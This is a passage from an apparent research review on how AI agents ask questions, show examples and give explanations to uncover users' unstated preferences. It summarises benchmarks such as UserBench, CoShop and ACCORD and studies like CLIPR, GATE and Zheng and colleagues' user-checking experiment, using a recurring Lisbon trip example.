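When one cluster is much larger, maximizing average utility can hurt users in the smaller one. Suppose a plan has five choices, 90% of users are in the larger cluster, and every user shares their cluster's tastes. Without asking, the agent gives everyone the majority's plan, for an average utility of 4.5. Asking one question would reveal the user's cluster but subtract one point, giving everyone a utility of 4. Not asking is better on average because it saves each user in the majority that point, but the other 10% get a plan in which every choice is wrong and end up four points worse off than if the agent had asked.

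Park and colleagues therefore also considered measures of welfare that give more weight to users who do badly. The best number of questions often rises when these users get moderate weight but falls again when the weight is extreme, partly because the effort of answering all n questions cancels out what a user gains.

A test of the pattern on real tastes used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The agent had to work out which two kinds each person liked best, and each question reduced utility by 0.3 of the value of a correct guess. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility. With more concern for inequality, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten.

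The model leaves out a lot that matters when planning a trip. Every choice counts equally, and every user finds questions equally tiresome. The agent knows the whole population's tastes exactly, which Park and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic because a language model's knowledge may be incomplete or biased. Users also always know their preferences and can answer any question correctly, even though the vacationer in the researchers' example does not know which type she is. The warning about averages probably still holds without these simplifications. An agent that asks only when the average user would benefit will tend to guess wrongly about people with unusual tastes, who stand to gain most from a question.

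### Do agents recognise when a question is unnecessary?

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, use a simpler rule that needs no probabilities. Let Γ(p) be the set of plans that are best if the user's preferences are p. The agent finds the plans that are best under every possibility:

R = Γ(p₁) ∩ Γ(p₂) ∩ …

If R contains a plan, the agent should act. If R is empty but each possibility has a workable plan, it should ask. If no plan can meet the constraints, asking about preferences won't help, so the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to the constraints. For example, it might suggest a higher budget to a traveller who wants a five-star hotel for $40 a night.

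In the flight example, plan A is best if she does not mind and plan B is best if she does, so R is empty and the agent should ask. If it found a third plan worth 100 to her in the first case and 80 in the second, it could book that one without asking. Value-of-information reasoning would lead to the same choices if asking had no downside. When asking does have a downside, the two approaches differ, because under Li and colleagues' rule the agent would still ask when it was 95% sure, for a gain of 3 points.

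One study tested language models on 4,320 problems about scheduling meetings, choosing apartments, allocating objects and matching two groups of people. The problems came in pairs. One problem in each pair gave the model enough information to act, and the other required it to ask or propose a change. A program calculated the right answers exactly.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, made the right decision on 92.6% of the problems but got both halves of a pair right only 85.6% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on problems where it should have acted. It got 14% of those problems wrong, compared with under 1% of the problems where it needed to ask or propose a change. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same tendency: 468 of its 551 errors were on problems where it should have acted. By the rule's definition, the answers to these needless questions could not have improved the result.

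The wording of the task made a large difference. On a subset of the problems, Astra got both halves of a pair right 85.7% of the time with the original instructions, 89.2% when the instructions spelled out what its answer had to contain, and 95.2% when it also had to give evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. Some of the needless questions may therefore come from models that ask about missing information without first working out what they would do with the answer. A developer could have a travel-planning agent write down the best plan for each possible answer before it asks anything.

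The benchmark counts a needless question and a missed one as equally bad, though on a real trip a needless question may waste ten seconds and a missed one may lose the fare. Asking too often could be sensible for an agent that is about to spend money. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a test with a finer scale, in which a solver calculates, for each hidden fact, how much worse the plan could be if that fact remained unknown. The test includes facts that make no difference to the plan, so it can distinguish useful questions from merely relevant ones.

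### Can training teach an agent to ask better questions?

M R and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask about whatever would improve the result most. They used image generation because detailed descriptions of photographs already existed. For each photograph, they split the description into separate details, hid between 1 and 15 of them, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. Qwen3-8B then questioned a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only what was asked. They rewarded Qwen3-8B according to the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description.

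The untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details when it could ask one question per detail, and the trained model recovered 78.2%. Without any questions they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so nearly all the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses. Knowing when to stop was harder, and trained assistants that could decide this for themselves asked fewer questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. Training with simulated users who could lose patience didn't help, even in tests with impatient users.

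The researchers then compared the untrained and trained assistants in 456 rounds with 76 people. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. With the trained assistant, people answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. Their images were also closer to the photograph. But the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and people read and wrote more text in total, so using it may not have felt like less work.

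Questions learned from simulated users also worked on real ones, which is encouraging. But the participants could look up any answer in the photograph, which they had in front of them throughout. The study is therefore about unspoken details, and someone planning a trip has no picture of it to consult. M R and colleagues acknowledge that people often have uncertain or changing preferences when they delegate a task. They also measured success by similarity to the photograph and did not show that users were more satisfied.

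### What questions do to the user's own checking

Questions take time and can annoy people. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found another possible drawback: people check an answer less carefully after an assistant has asked them about it.

They ran an online experiment with 180 people and six everyday scenarios: buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, planning a trip to New York, finding an apartment, buying a car and arranging a group dinner. Each scenario had three sub-decisions, each combining a constraint with a preference that the scenario left open. In the smart-lock scenario, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves or have someone else do it.

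Half the participants got a recommendation straight away. The others first answered questions about their preferences in two of the three sub-decisions. Everyone completed three scenarios, receiving one correct recommendation and two that each broke one constraint. For people who had answered questions, one error was in a sub-decision the assistant had asked about and the other was in the one it had not.

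The errors never contradicted a participant's stated preference. For example, someone who chose to install the lock herself would get a recommendation for self-installation, but with a lock that took two weeks to arrive. The list of constraints stayed on the screen, so she could spot the problem by checking the recommendation against it.

| | No questions | After questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
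| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a recommendation with an error unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the error in a request for changes | 38% | 30% |
| Asked for a change because of a personal preference | 19% | 11% |

People who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood their needs better. They were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check, though they did not report more trust in the assistant. They also accepted more recommendations, and some of this increase was justified because the recommendations now matched their preferences. But they accepted more of the wrong recommendations too. The difference in how often people named the error was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that questions made people worse at finding errors overall.

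People who had answered questions were also more likely to accept a recommendation unchanged when the error was in the sub-decision the assistant had asked them about (60%) than when it was in the other one (43%), and less likely to name the error (23% versus 37%). Answering a question about installation may make the whole subject feel settled, or people may look less closely at a paragraph that follows their own choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the assistant picked an option at random in the sub-decision it hadn't asked about, so that paragraph was also less likely to suit the reader.

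For a rough estimate of this loss, suppose one plan in five contains such an error, and using a faulty plan loses the traveller 100 points. If questions make her 13 percentage points more likely to accept a faulty plan, they lose her an average of 0.2 × 0.13 × 100 = 2.6 points. The question about the flight would still be well worth asking if it gained her 18 points, but if it gained her only 3, it would be worth almost nothing even before counting her time. People who have to use the plans they accept might be more careful than Zheng and colleagues' participants, who did not. An agent can also reduce the loss by rechecking the constraints in the parts of the plan where it has asked about preferences.

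### Using past behaviour instead

An agent that knows its user may not need to ask. If the traveller has avoided early flights on every trip for five years, the agent might estimate a 0.05 chance that she does not mind them. It would then book plan B, and a question would be worth only 0.05 × 40 = 2 points.

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, present a system called CLIPR that combines a few early questions with what it learns later. It works in four steps:

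1. CLIPR looks at examples of the tasks it will face and asks the user about preferences that would affect them.
2. It turns the answers into a short list of written rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold", and uses the rules to make decisions.
3. The user accepts or corrects each decision. If accuracy drops unusually far, CLIPR considers whether its rules are at fault and may ask another question.
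4. It adopts a revised rule only if the revision does at least as well on decisions that the user has already judged.

Early questions can be worth asking even when no single decision would justify them. A question worth 3 points for one trip could be worth up to 30 over ten similar trips, since the traveller only has to answer it once.

Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR on three sets of household tasks with simulated users, where several actions would meet a request but only one matched the user's preferences. The table shows accuracy for CLIPR, for a model that had no information about the user, and for GATE, an earlier method that asks questions but keeps the conversation instead of writing rules.

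| Tasks | No information | GATE | CLIPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous kitchen requests | 50.3% | 64.0% | 83.3% |
| Tidying objects away | 28.0% | 33.8% | 47.8% |
| Fetching objects | 30.8% | 60.3% | 67.1% |

With 30 real participants, CLIPR chose the preferred action 84.0% of the time on familiar kinds of kitchen request, compared with 69.5% for GATE. On unfamiliar requests, CLIPR scored 87.3% and GATE 85.3%. CLIPR also did better than CIPHER, a method that learns from users' corrections, and participants found it took less effort. But CLIPR still got more than half the tidying tasks wrong, so having a list of rules does not guarantee that an agent knows what someone wants.

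Stored rules are least reliable when the occasion changes. The rule about cold drinks came from a participant who said "Cold, always", but she was presumably not thinking of a winter evening when she has a sore throat. The traveller may have avoided early flights because she usually travels alone and has no reason to hurry. If she is now meeting friends who are on the 6 a.m. flight, the chance that she does not mind flying early might be 0.5. Asking her is then worth 20 points, but an agent still relying on the old figure of 0.05 would value the question at 2 and not ask. Past behaviour can also have several explanations. She may have chosen ten o'clock flights because they were cheaper, in which case her bookings are weak evidence of when she likes to get up.

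Some of CLIPR's rules include their own conditions. The same participant wanted no caffeine after 2 p.m., and CLIPR wrote a rule against caffeine after lunch. But a user can only mention the conditions she thinks of. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay stable while the system is in use, and leave more complex conditional preferences to future work. If a user's tastes changed, CLIPR's check on new rules could even make the old rule harder to replace, because her earlier judgements would support it. For the traveller, the agent could keep the rule as its best guess and ask one short question about the occasion, such as who she is travelling with.

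CLIPR also learns from the user's reaction after it has acted. This is reasonable for a robot that brings a drink, since it can go back for another. If an agent learned the traveller's flight preferences this way, she could reject a non-refundable ticket only after the agent had paid for it. Guessing first is more attractive when she can correct the plan before the agent commits to it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) accounts for this by comparing the benefit of a question with the benefit of a later correction.

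## Which kinds of interaction bring unstated preferences out?

A question doesn't help if the user can't answer it. The Lisbon traveller can say straight away that she hates 6 a.m. flights, but if she doesn't know that Lisbon is hilly, she can't say how steep a walk back to the hotel she would accept. An agent therefore has to decide whether to try to bring out a preference and how to do it, and the best method depends on what the user needs before she can answer.

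### Three types of feature

Saracay and colleagues call their model of users who form preferences during a conversation CoPref, short for "co-constructed preferences". It sorts the features of a product into three types, which the researchers took from economics:

- A search feature is one that the user can judge without help, such as price or size.
- An experience feature is one that she can judge only after seeing some options.
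- A credence feature is one that she can judge only after learning something about the subject. Few shoppers can say whether they prefer viscose or lyocell until someone explains how the fabrics differ.

An agent can ask a question, show an example or give an explanation. In the model, each brings out preferences about only some types of feature.

| | Question | Example | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
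| Search feature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Experience feature | No | Yes | No |
| Credence feature | No | No | Yes |

The user begins with preferences about a few search features, which make up the set S₁. After each message from the agent, the set grows:

S_(t+1) = S_t ∪ U_t

where U_t contains the features that the agent's message at turn t mentioned in a way that suits their type.

Suppose the traveller starts with a set of preferences about price and the length of her stay. The agent asks when she would like to fly, what activities she has in mind and whether she minds hills. Departure time is a search feature for her, so it joins the set. The other two questions bring out no preferences. The agent then shows her the tile workshop, and a preference about hands-on activities joins the set. A preference about hills joins only after the agent explains that some hotels are a long climb from the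 nearest metro station.

When the conversation ends, she judges the agent's suggestions using only the features in her set. Even if the agent finds the hotel that suits her best, she might pass over it, because hotels at the top and bottom of a hill look equally good to someone who hasn't thought about hills.

Participants in the sweater study who asked for examples or an explanation then got the question again. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after reading an explanation. Eleven of the 25 participants had features of all three types. Gender was the only feature that was the same type for everyone, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of which features need explaining.

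These percentages show that people who ask for help can usually answer after getting it, but not that the type of help mattered, because everyone received the type they had asked for. Some people might also have come up with an answer if asked a second time without help, which the researchers didn't test. They counted any written answer as a preference and did not check whether it lasted. But the percentages may be too low, because someone who said "I don't care" after seeing examples did not count as having formed a preference, while someone who said it at the start counted as already having one.

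### Agents that ask but don't explain

Saracay and colleagues built the CoShop benchmark to test how agents cope with users like these. An agent has to help each of 300 simulated users find a particular piece of clothing, film or book in catalogues of roughly 27,000 to 39,000 items. Each simulated user represents a real person, and her target is the last item that person bought or rated highly. At first she has preferences about two to four features on average, although the typical target has about 37 features in the clothing catalogue and 88 in the other two.

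The agent can talk with the user for up to five turns, in which it may ask 20 questions and show ten items. It then searches the catalogue alone and writes a report recommending five items. She picks one based on the report and the preferences she has formed, and the two of them succeed only if she picks the target.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it received all of the user's preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to bring them out in conversation. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when every feature was a search feature, so that the user could answer any question, and 27.7% with all three types of feature. Unstated preferences therefore made the task much harder even when questions were enough to bring them out, and including preferences that questions couldn't bring out roughly halved GPT-5.2's score. The best result by any of the five models in any catalogue was 56%, and the best for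 books was 20%.

The agents asked many questions and showed several items, but in a typical conversation they explained nothing, even though their instructions summarized the three types of feature. Many of the questions were also wasted. In about a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked the user to confirm something she had already said, such as whether a preference for mysteries was a strict requirement.

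The researchers found two reasons users often failed to pick the target even when it was among the five recommendations. Some reports left out or misdescribed features, so the user couldn't tell that an item suited her. And some users had formed too few preferences to choose between similar items. To separate these causes, they repeated the final choice, first with complete descriptions and then also with a user who knew all her preferences. For four of the five models, missing preferences explained most of the failures. Fully informed users also picked the target more often than the agent had ranked it first, so a well-informed user was a better judge than the agent.

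When complete descriptions of example items replaced the agent's own, users talking with GPT-4.1 mini formed preferences about 61% of the relevant features instead of 44%, and the model's score rose from 36% to 46%. Two models scored lower in all three catalogues when they were given the user's purchase or rating history.

But unlike a real traveller, a simulated user can read a description of 80 features without getting bored. CoPref also assumes that one mention of a feature is always enough and that users never forget a preference. Both assumptions make the simulated users easier to help than real people.

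Other parts of the benchmark may make the simulated users harder to help. The benchmark bases each user's feature types on past purchases and ratings, sometimes with odd results. For all 100 users in the book catalogue, the author's name is a credence feature, so a simulated reader needs an explanation before she can prefer one author to another, whereas many real readers start with an author they like. The language model that detects which features an agent has mentioned identified questions correctly only 74% of the time. I would put less weight on the exact scores, especially as newer models may do better, and more on the finding that agents kept asking questions when an example or explanation would have helped.

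### When she can answer but nobody has asked

People can state some of their preferences if they are simply asked a good question. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 come up with the questions. They called this method GATE, and CLIPR later improved on it. They tried three versions. One asked open-ended questions, such as what hobbies a person enjoys and why. Another asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person likes reading about health. The third made up specific cases and asked for a reaction, such as whether the person would read an invented article about fusion cuisine.

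The 388 participants each spent five minutes on one method and one subject: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of answering questions. In the articles task, others labelled existing articles.

Afterwards, participants judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that they would say yes to each. If it estimated 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no.

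GATE's questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven when the score also rewarded learning quickly. The yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on every subject, though the difference on stealing bread could have been due to chance. Open-ended questions did particularly well for articles, where they clearly beat labelling. People generally found answering questions less mentally demanding than writing the paragraph.

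On email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information about the person. This might be noise, but some people had also misdescribed what they wanted. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu", so a specific case brought out a preference that the person's rule had left out.

An open-ended question could reveal the Lisbon traveller's dislike of dawn flights even if the agent hadn't thought to ask about flights. Human travel agents ask clients about memorable trips, and an AI agent could ask her about one that went badly. If she describes a taxi at 3:30 a.m. and a ruined first day, the agent learns that she dislikes early flights and perhaps that she needs her sleep. A yes-or-no question would be quicker, but only if the agent already suspected that flights mattered.

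The drawback is that the user has to write more, and the agent has to interpret what they write. In an example from Li and colleagues, someone who says they like articles about tennis might follow the professional tour or want to improve their own serve. Personal stories can also reveal more than a person intended, and the researchers warn that a little information about someone can sometimes predict much more.

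Li and colleagues also looked for signs that GPT-4's questions had changed people's preferences. On each test case, about the same share of people said yes whether they had talked with GPT-4 or written a paragraph. This suggests that the questions didn't cause a large shift in one direction, but they could have pushed some people towards yes and others towards no without changing the shares. The study also didn't test an assistant with something to sell, as a booking agent might have.

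### When she needs something to react to

A traveller who can't describe the right hotel may still know what is wrong with a particular one. Example critiquing makes use of this. A tool shows the user some options, and she says what she dislikes about them. The tool adds each objection to its list of her preferences and finds better options, and the process repeats until she is happy with one.

An early example was the Automated Travel Assistant, which Linden, Hanks and Lesh presented in 1997. As Viappiani and colleagues describe it, the traveller stated some conditions for her trip and saw the three flights that matched them best. She could then add or change conditions. The assistant also showed extreme options, such as the first and last flights of the day. Someone who hadn't thought about departure times might see the first flight and realise that it left too early for her.

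Suppose an agent shows the Lisbon traveller a central hotel above a row of bars, and she says it looks noisy. The agent then shows her a quiet hotel 25 minutes' walk away, and she says it's a bit far but she would take it. Her two replies show that she wants a quiet, central hotel and that quiet matters more to her. A form that asked her to tick "central" would not have shown which mattered more.

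A form can also lead people to state preferences they don't have. The student in Viappiani and colleagues' housing example would be happiest in the unfurnished 600-franc studio. If she has to state on a form whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment, she may choose "apartment" only because apartments are usually unfurnished. An apartment will then rank above the studio.

The tool has to remember her earlier objections. Suppose it starts with the cheapest option, a furnished room, and after each objection looks for the most similar option without that fault:

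1. She objects to the furniture, and it shows her a 600-franc apartment 14 minutes away.
2. She objects to the distance, and it shows her an 800-franc apartment seven minutes away.
3. She objects to the rent, and it goes back to the 600-franc apartment.

She could keep repeating the same objections forever without seeing the studio. If the tool combined them, it would find the studio after the second one.

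Remembering objections is not enough if all the examples look alike. Someone who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life may see only standard models that weigh about three kilograms, and never think to say that she would like a lighter one. Viappiani and colleagues therefore added suggestions, which are options that would become the best choice if the user turned out to have one more preference. They score each option as follows:

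score = 1 − (1 − P₁δ₁)(1 − P₂δ₂) … (1 − Pₙδₙ)

Each P is the probability that the user has an unstated preference about one attribute, such as distance. Each δ estimates how likely such a preference would be to put this option ahead of everything now ranked above it.

Suppose the tool knows only that the student wants a low rent, and sets every P at 0.5. For the studio, δ is 0.5 for the type of housing, 0.2 for distance and 0.5 for furniture, so

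score = 1 − 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.75 ≈ 0.49

This is the highest score of any option, so the tool would show her the studio, which she likes best, before she said anything about distance or furniture.

In simulations with a catalogue of 200 items, suggestions chosen in this way brought out more than 90% of the users' preferences, compared with 22% for extreme options like those of the Automated Travel Assistant. The simulated users made this easier by stating a hidden preference whenever a suggestion gave them a reason to, which real people may not do.

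The researchers then tested the suggestions on 40 people, mostly undergraduates, who searched real housing offers. Everyone used two versions of the tool, one that showed six close matches and one that showed three close matches and three suggestions. The participants then looked through all 100 offers and said which they liked best. A version counted as accurate if it had already led them to that offer.

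| | Accuracy with the first version | Accuracy with the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Matches only, then suggestions | 45% | 80% |
| Suggestions, then matches only | 72% | 67% |

The order of the versions matters because people learn about housing as they search. If practice alone had caused the improvement in the first group, the second group should have improved too, but it didn't. Participants stated an average of 5.8 preferences with suggestions and 4.8 without. The extra preferences seem to have helped. Among people who missed their favourite the first time, 83% of those who stated more preferences on their second search found it, compared with 45% of the rest.

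In a separate experiment, *Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools* (Viappiani and colleagues, 2006) compared example critiquing with filling in a form, which is still the first step on ordinary booking sites. People who critiqued examples made accurate decisions almost three times as often, with only slightly more effort.

Example critiquing can be quick. Choosing took an average of 7 minutes 39 seconds for people who began with the suggestions and 8 minutes 9 seconds for those who began without them. It may work less well for a whole trip, because the housing offers had ten attributes, while a trip combines flights, hotels and activities, each with its own attributes. In their work on conversational recommendation, Farmaner and colleagues point out that critiquing takes longer as catalogues grow and items have more attributes, and that users get confused when nothing matches their critiques.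 An agent could limit the work by having the traveller compare two or three complete trips before asking about details.

Suggestions can also affect how much people spend. In the group that saw suggestions second, the average rent of the chosen home rose from 587 to 613 francs. The researchers think people may pay more for a home that suits them better. This is plausible because most of those who switched said their new choice was better. But a company that earns a commission on each booking would profit from the same effect, so higher spending alone doesn't show that suggestions help.

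### When she lacks a fact

Examples don't help with a feature that the user can't see in them. The traveller could look at photographs of 20 hotels without realising that half are at the top of a long flight of steps. She needs an explanation, such as "This hotel is ten minutes from the metro, but the walk back is steep. The other one is on flat ground and costs $15 more a night." She can then decide whether the climb bothers her.

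The agent usually has to offer an explanation before the user asks for one. A traveller who thinks the city is flat has no reason to ask about hills. In the sweater study, participants could request an explanation of shoulder styles because the question had just mentioned them.

The explanation above takes a few seconds to read, but an agent that explained everything that might matter would overwhelm her with facts about tram routes and tourist taxes. It could limit itself to facts that distinguish the plans it is considering. If every hotel within her budget is on a hill, choosing a different one won't spare her the climb, so the agent need only warn her to pack good shoes.

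Explanations probably carry the most risk of steering the user, since she relies on the agent for facts she can't easily judge. An agent could truthfully describe the same hotel as having "a steep walk back" or "a spectacular hilltop location." Figures such as the number of steps are harder to slant. Comparing at least two options also helps, because she learns what she would give up by avoiding the hill.

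### When she needs to see the plan

Other preferences concern how the parts of a plan fit together, and the user may notice them only when she sees a draft. Some systems therefore make the plan a document that the user and the agent can both edit. The agents in Collaborative Gym also shared an editor with their users.

*Cocoa* (2024) describes an agent that works inside a document editor. The user highlights a question in her notes and clicks a button, and the agent proposes steps for answering it. She can edit the steps, and then she and the agent carry them out together, dividing the work and building on each other's results. In the main example, a fictional researcher named Nora wants to know how agents could ask people for feedback but doesn't know where to start. Reacting to a list of steps is easier for her than writing one from scratch.

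*Magentic-UI* (2025) presents a system that shows the user an editable plan after she describes her task and before the agent acts. Once she accepts the plan, the system tracks progress by counting completed steps. The paper suggests three possible benefits of planning together. The user can add what she already knows about the task, she may be better than the agent at some kinds of planning, and she may not have to watch the agent as closely later because she knows what it will do.

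In both systems, the plan is a list of steps, such as "search for hotels in the centre", rather than a finished itinerary. A traveller who sees that step can change "in the centre" to "somewhere quiet" if she already knows she wants quiet. But the agent hasn't searched yet, so the plan can't bring out preferences she would form only on seeing particular hotels. If she and the agent work through the steps together, she can also respond to what it finds. An agent planning a trip could show her the steps first and a draft itinerary after it has searched.

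Suppose a traveler adds "with a view of the sea" to the hotel step of her plan. The agent finds no such hotel within her budget and leaves a note beside the step. She deletes the condition and adds a new step for the last evening, "find a restaurant overlooking the water". The agent has learned what she would accept instead without having to ask her.

*Cocoa* acknowledges that editing takes work. Changing one step can also leave the rest of the plan incoherent. If the traveller switches to a restaurant half an hour down the coast, she can no longer go to a nine o'clock concert in the city. The agent needs to recheck the plan after each edit and point out any conflicts, so that she doesn't have to find them all herself.

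A draft also steers the user, because she starts from the agent's choices and may not think of alternatives. The parts she leaves alone are hard to interpret, since she may like them or may not have read them. If she rewrites the restaurant step and ignores a 6 a.m. flight, the agent shouldn't infer that she is happy with the flight. It could ask her about it before paying for the ticket.

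## How well do agents satisfy preferences they were not told?

In tests with simulated users, agents have usually finished the task but missed at least one thing the user wanted. Tests with real people are rarer, and it is harder to tell what they show about control.

### A traveller who only hints

The scenarios in UserBench (July 2025) draw on 82 possible preferences about flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants. A simulated traveller, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o, at first tells the agent only the basic facts of the trip and which bookings are needed. If the agent asks about one of the traveller's preferences, the traveller answers with a hint, and Qian and colleagues call that preference actively elicited. If the agent makes no progress for a while, the traveller volunteers a hint, and they call the preference passively elicited.

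For each booking, the agent searches a list containing a few options that satisfy every preference and 15 that don't. It earns 1 point for choosing the best-value option that satisfies every preference, 0.8 for choosing any other option that does, and 0 otherwise. The table shows results for four of the 11 models when the agent could choose only one option per booking.

| Model | Average score | Actively elicited | Passively elicited |
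|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 24.1% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.31 | 26.3% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.21 | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.17 | 12.9% | 12.5% |

No model uncovered more than 26.3% of the preferences by asking questions. On average across the 11 models, the agent's choice satisfied all the relevant preferences in only 22% of bookings. The agents could use the search tool well enough (82% of GPT-4o's searches were valid), but only 28% of GPT-4o's messages to the traveller successfully probed a preference. Allowing longer conversations did not reliably help, because many agents repeated themselves or wandered off topic.

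Agents also did not always use the preferences they learned. Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered the most preferences but scored slightly below GPT-4o. Agents did worse when a single booking had to satisfy many preferences than when the same number was spread over several bookings.

In another version of the test, an agent could offer several options for each booking, and only the best one counted. GPT-4o's score more than doubled to 0.71, while the share of preferences it uncovered fell from 27% to 15%. The score rose because the agent covered more possibilities, without understanding the traveller any better. A list of a dozen hotels may well include the right one, but the traveller still has to find it.

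### Fallbacks and surprises

*ACCORD*, from August 2026, has 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios, which also include flexible, impossible and unformed preferences. In the shopping tasks, the agent searches a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products. In the travel tasks, it makes two to four bookings, each from about 14 options. GPT-5.1 simulates the user.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the five models. With the standard prompt, it scored 0.81 out of 1 on travel but satisfied every preference in only 21% of trips. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.80 and satisfied every preference in 13% of trips, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.65 and did so in 6%. The highest such rate in *ACCORD* was 29%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on shopping with a different prompt.

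These percentages partly reflect how many preferences each trip has. If an agent had an independent 81% chance of satisfying each of 11 preferences, it would satisfy all of them only about 10% of the time. A trip that misses only a minor preference may still be good.

The next table gives the average satisfaction of three categories of preference with the standard prompt, counting only tasks that the agent finished.

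| Model | Shopping: hard | Shopping: unachievable | Shopping: triggered | Travel: hard | Travel: unachievable | Travel: triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

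Soft preferences scored between 0.78 and 0.95, but an agent gets partial credit even when it misses one.

*ACCORD* describes triggered preferences as the hardest category in both domains. The scores support this for shopping, but in travel, unachievable preferences were about as hard or harder for every model except Llama.

Task design probably explains much of the difference. For triggered preferences in shopping, the designers picked product options that a shopper would be unlikely to think of. In one task, the user wants a tub of protein powder with 19 servings but says so only if the agent mentions that size. Agents rarely said enough to trigger these preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent an average of 2.2 messages per shopping task, and DeepSeek-V3.2 sent none in more than half of its tasks. In travel, an agent can satisfy a triggered preference by accident. It has only 14 options to choose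 from, so it may find the correct booking by following the user's other preferences, and that booking always satisfies the triggered ones too.

The designers made this kind of luck much less likely for each unachievable preference in travel by adding a decoy that satisfies everything except the user's fallback. If the Lisbon traveller wants a sea view but would settle for a balcony, the decoy would be a hotel that suits her in every other way but has no balcony. The agent may book it unless it learns that she wants a view, discovers that no hotel within her budget has one, tells her so, and asks what she would like instead. *ACCORD* does not describe similar decoys in the shopping tasks.

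Two details make the scores for triggered preferences less certain. The shopping scenarios contain only about 35 of these preferences in total, so a few lucky purchases could noticeably change a model's score. When the designers checked the simulated user, it revealed a triggered preference in only 75% to 78% of the cases where it should have, so the simulator may have caused some of the agents' failures.

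### Why didn't a reminder to ask help?

The designers also tried a prompt that required the agent to state before every step whether it was unsure about a relevant preference. If it was unsure, it had to message the user next; otherwise, it had to take an action such as searching or booking.

With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall travel score rose from 0.810 to 0.816 and GPT-5.1's fell from 0.650 to 0.633. The weaker models asked so many questions that they ran out of turns. DeepSeek-V3.2 finished 57% of trips, down from 100%, and Llama finished 23%, down from 96%.

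Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask more, sending an average of 7.5 messages per trip instead of 4.5, but its scores for unachievable and triggered preferences barely changed. One likely reason is that the prompt helps only with gaps the agent has already noticed. An agent that has never considered tile workshops won't think to ask whether the Lisbon traveller would enjoy one. To bring out that preference, it would have to show her what is distinctive about Lisbon, which the prompt did not tell it to do.

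*ACCORD* concludes that agents need training because prompting is not enough. This may be right, but the designers tested only one alternative prompt, and a prompt that told agents to point out unusual features might have done better. CoShop provides some evidence against this, since its agents explained almost nothing even though their instructions described the features that need explaining.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

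*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The tasks, such as returning an order, came from τ-Bench, a test of customer-service agents. GPT-4o was the agent throughout.

The agent's success rate was 67% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, with nothing else changed. If two research groups use different models to simulate the customer, a nine-point gap between their agents may come from the simulators rather than the agents.

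The agent's success with simulated users also did not predict its success with people. The agent worked with American participants on 18 tasks chosen to cover a range of difficulty. It succeeded with them in 31% of attempts at tasks where it had always failed in simulation, but in only 39% of attempts at tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. Chance probably explains some of the mismatch, since the researchers based each task's difficulty on just five simulated runs. The agent succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation predicted the second group's results less well.

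Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users and 24% of the failures with people. People more often misunderstood the task or followed only part of it. A developer who studied only simulated conversations might therefore work on the wrong problems.

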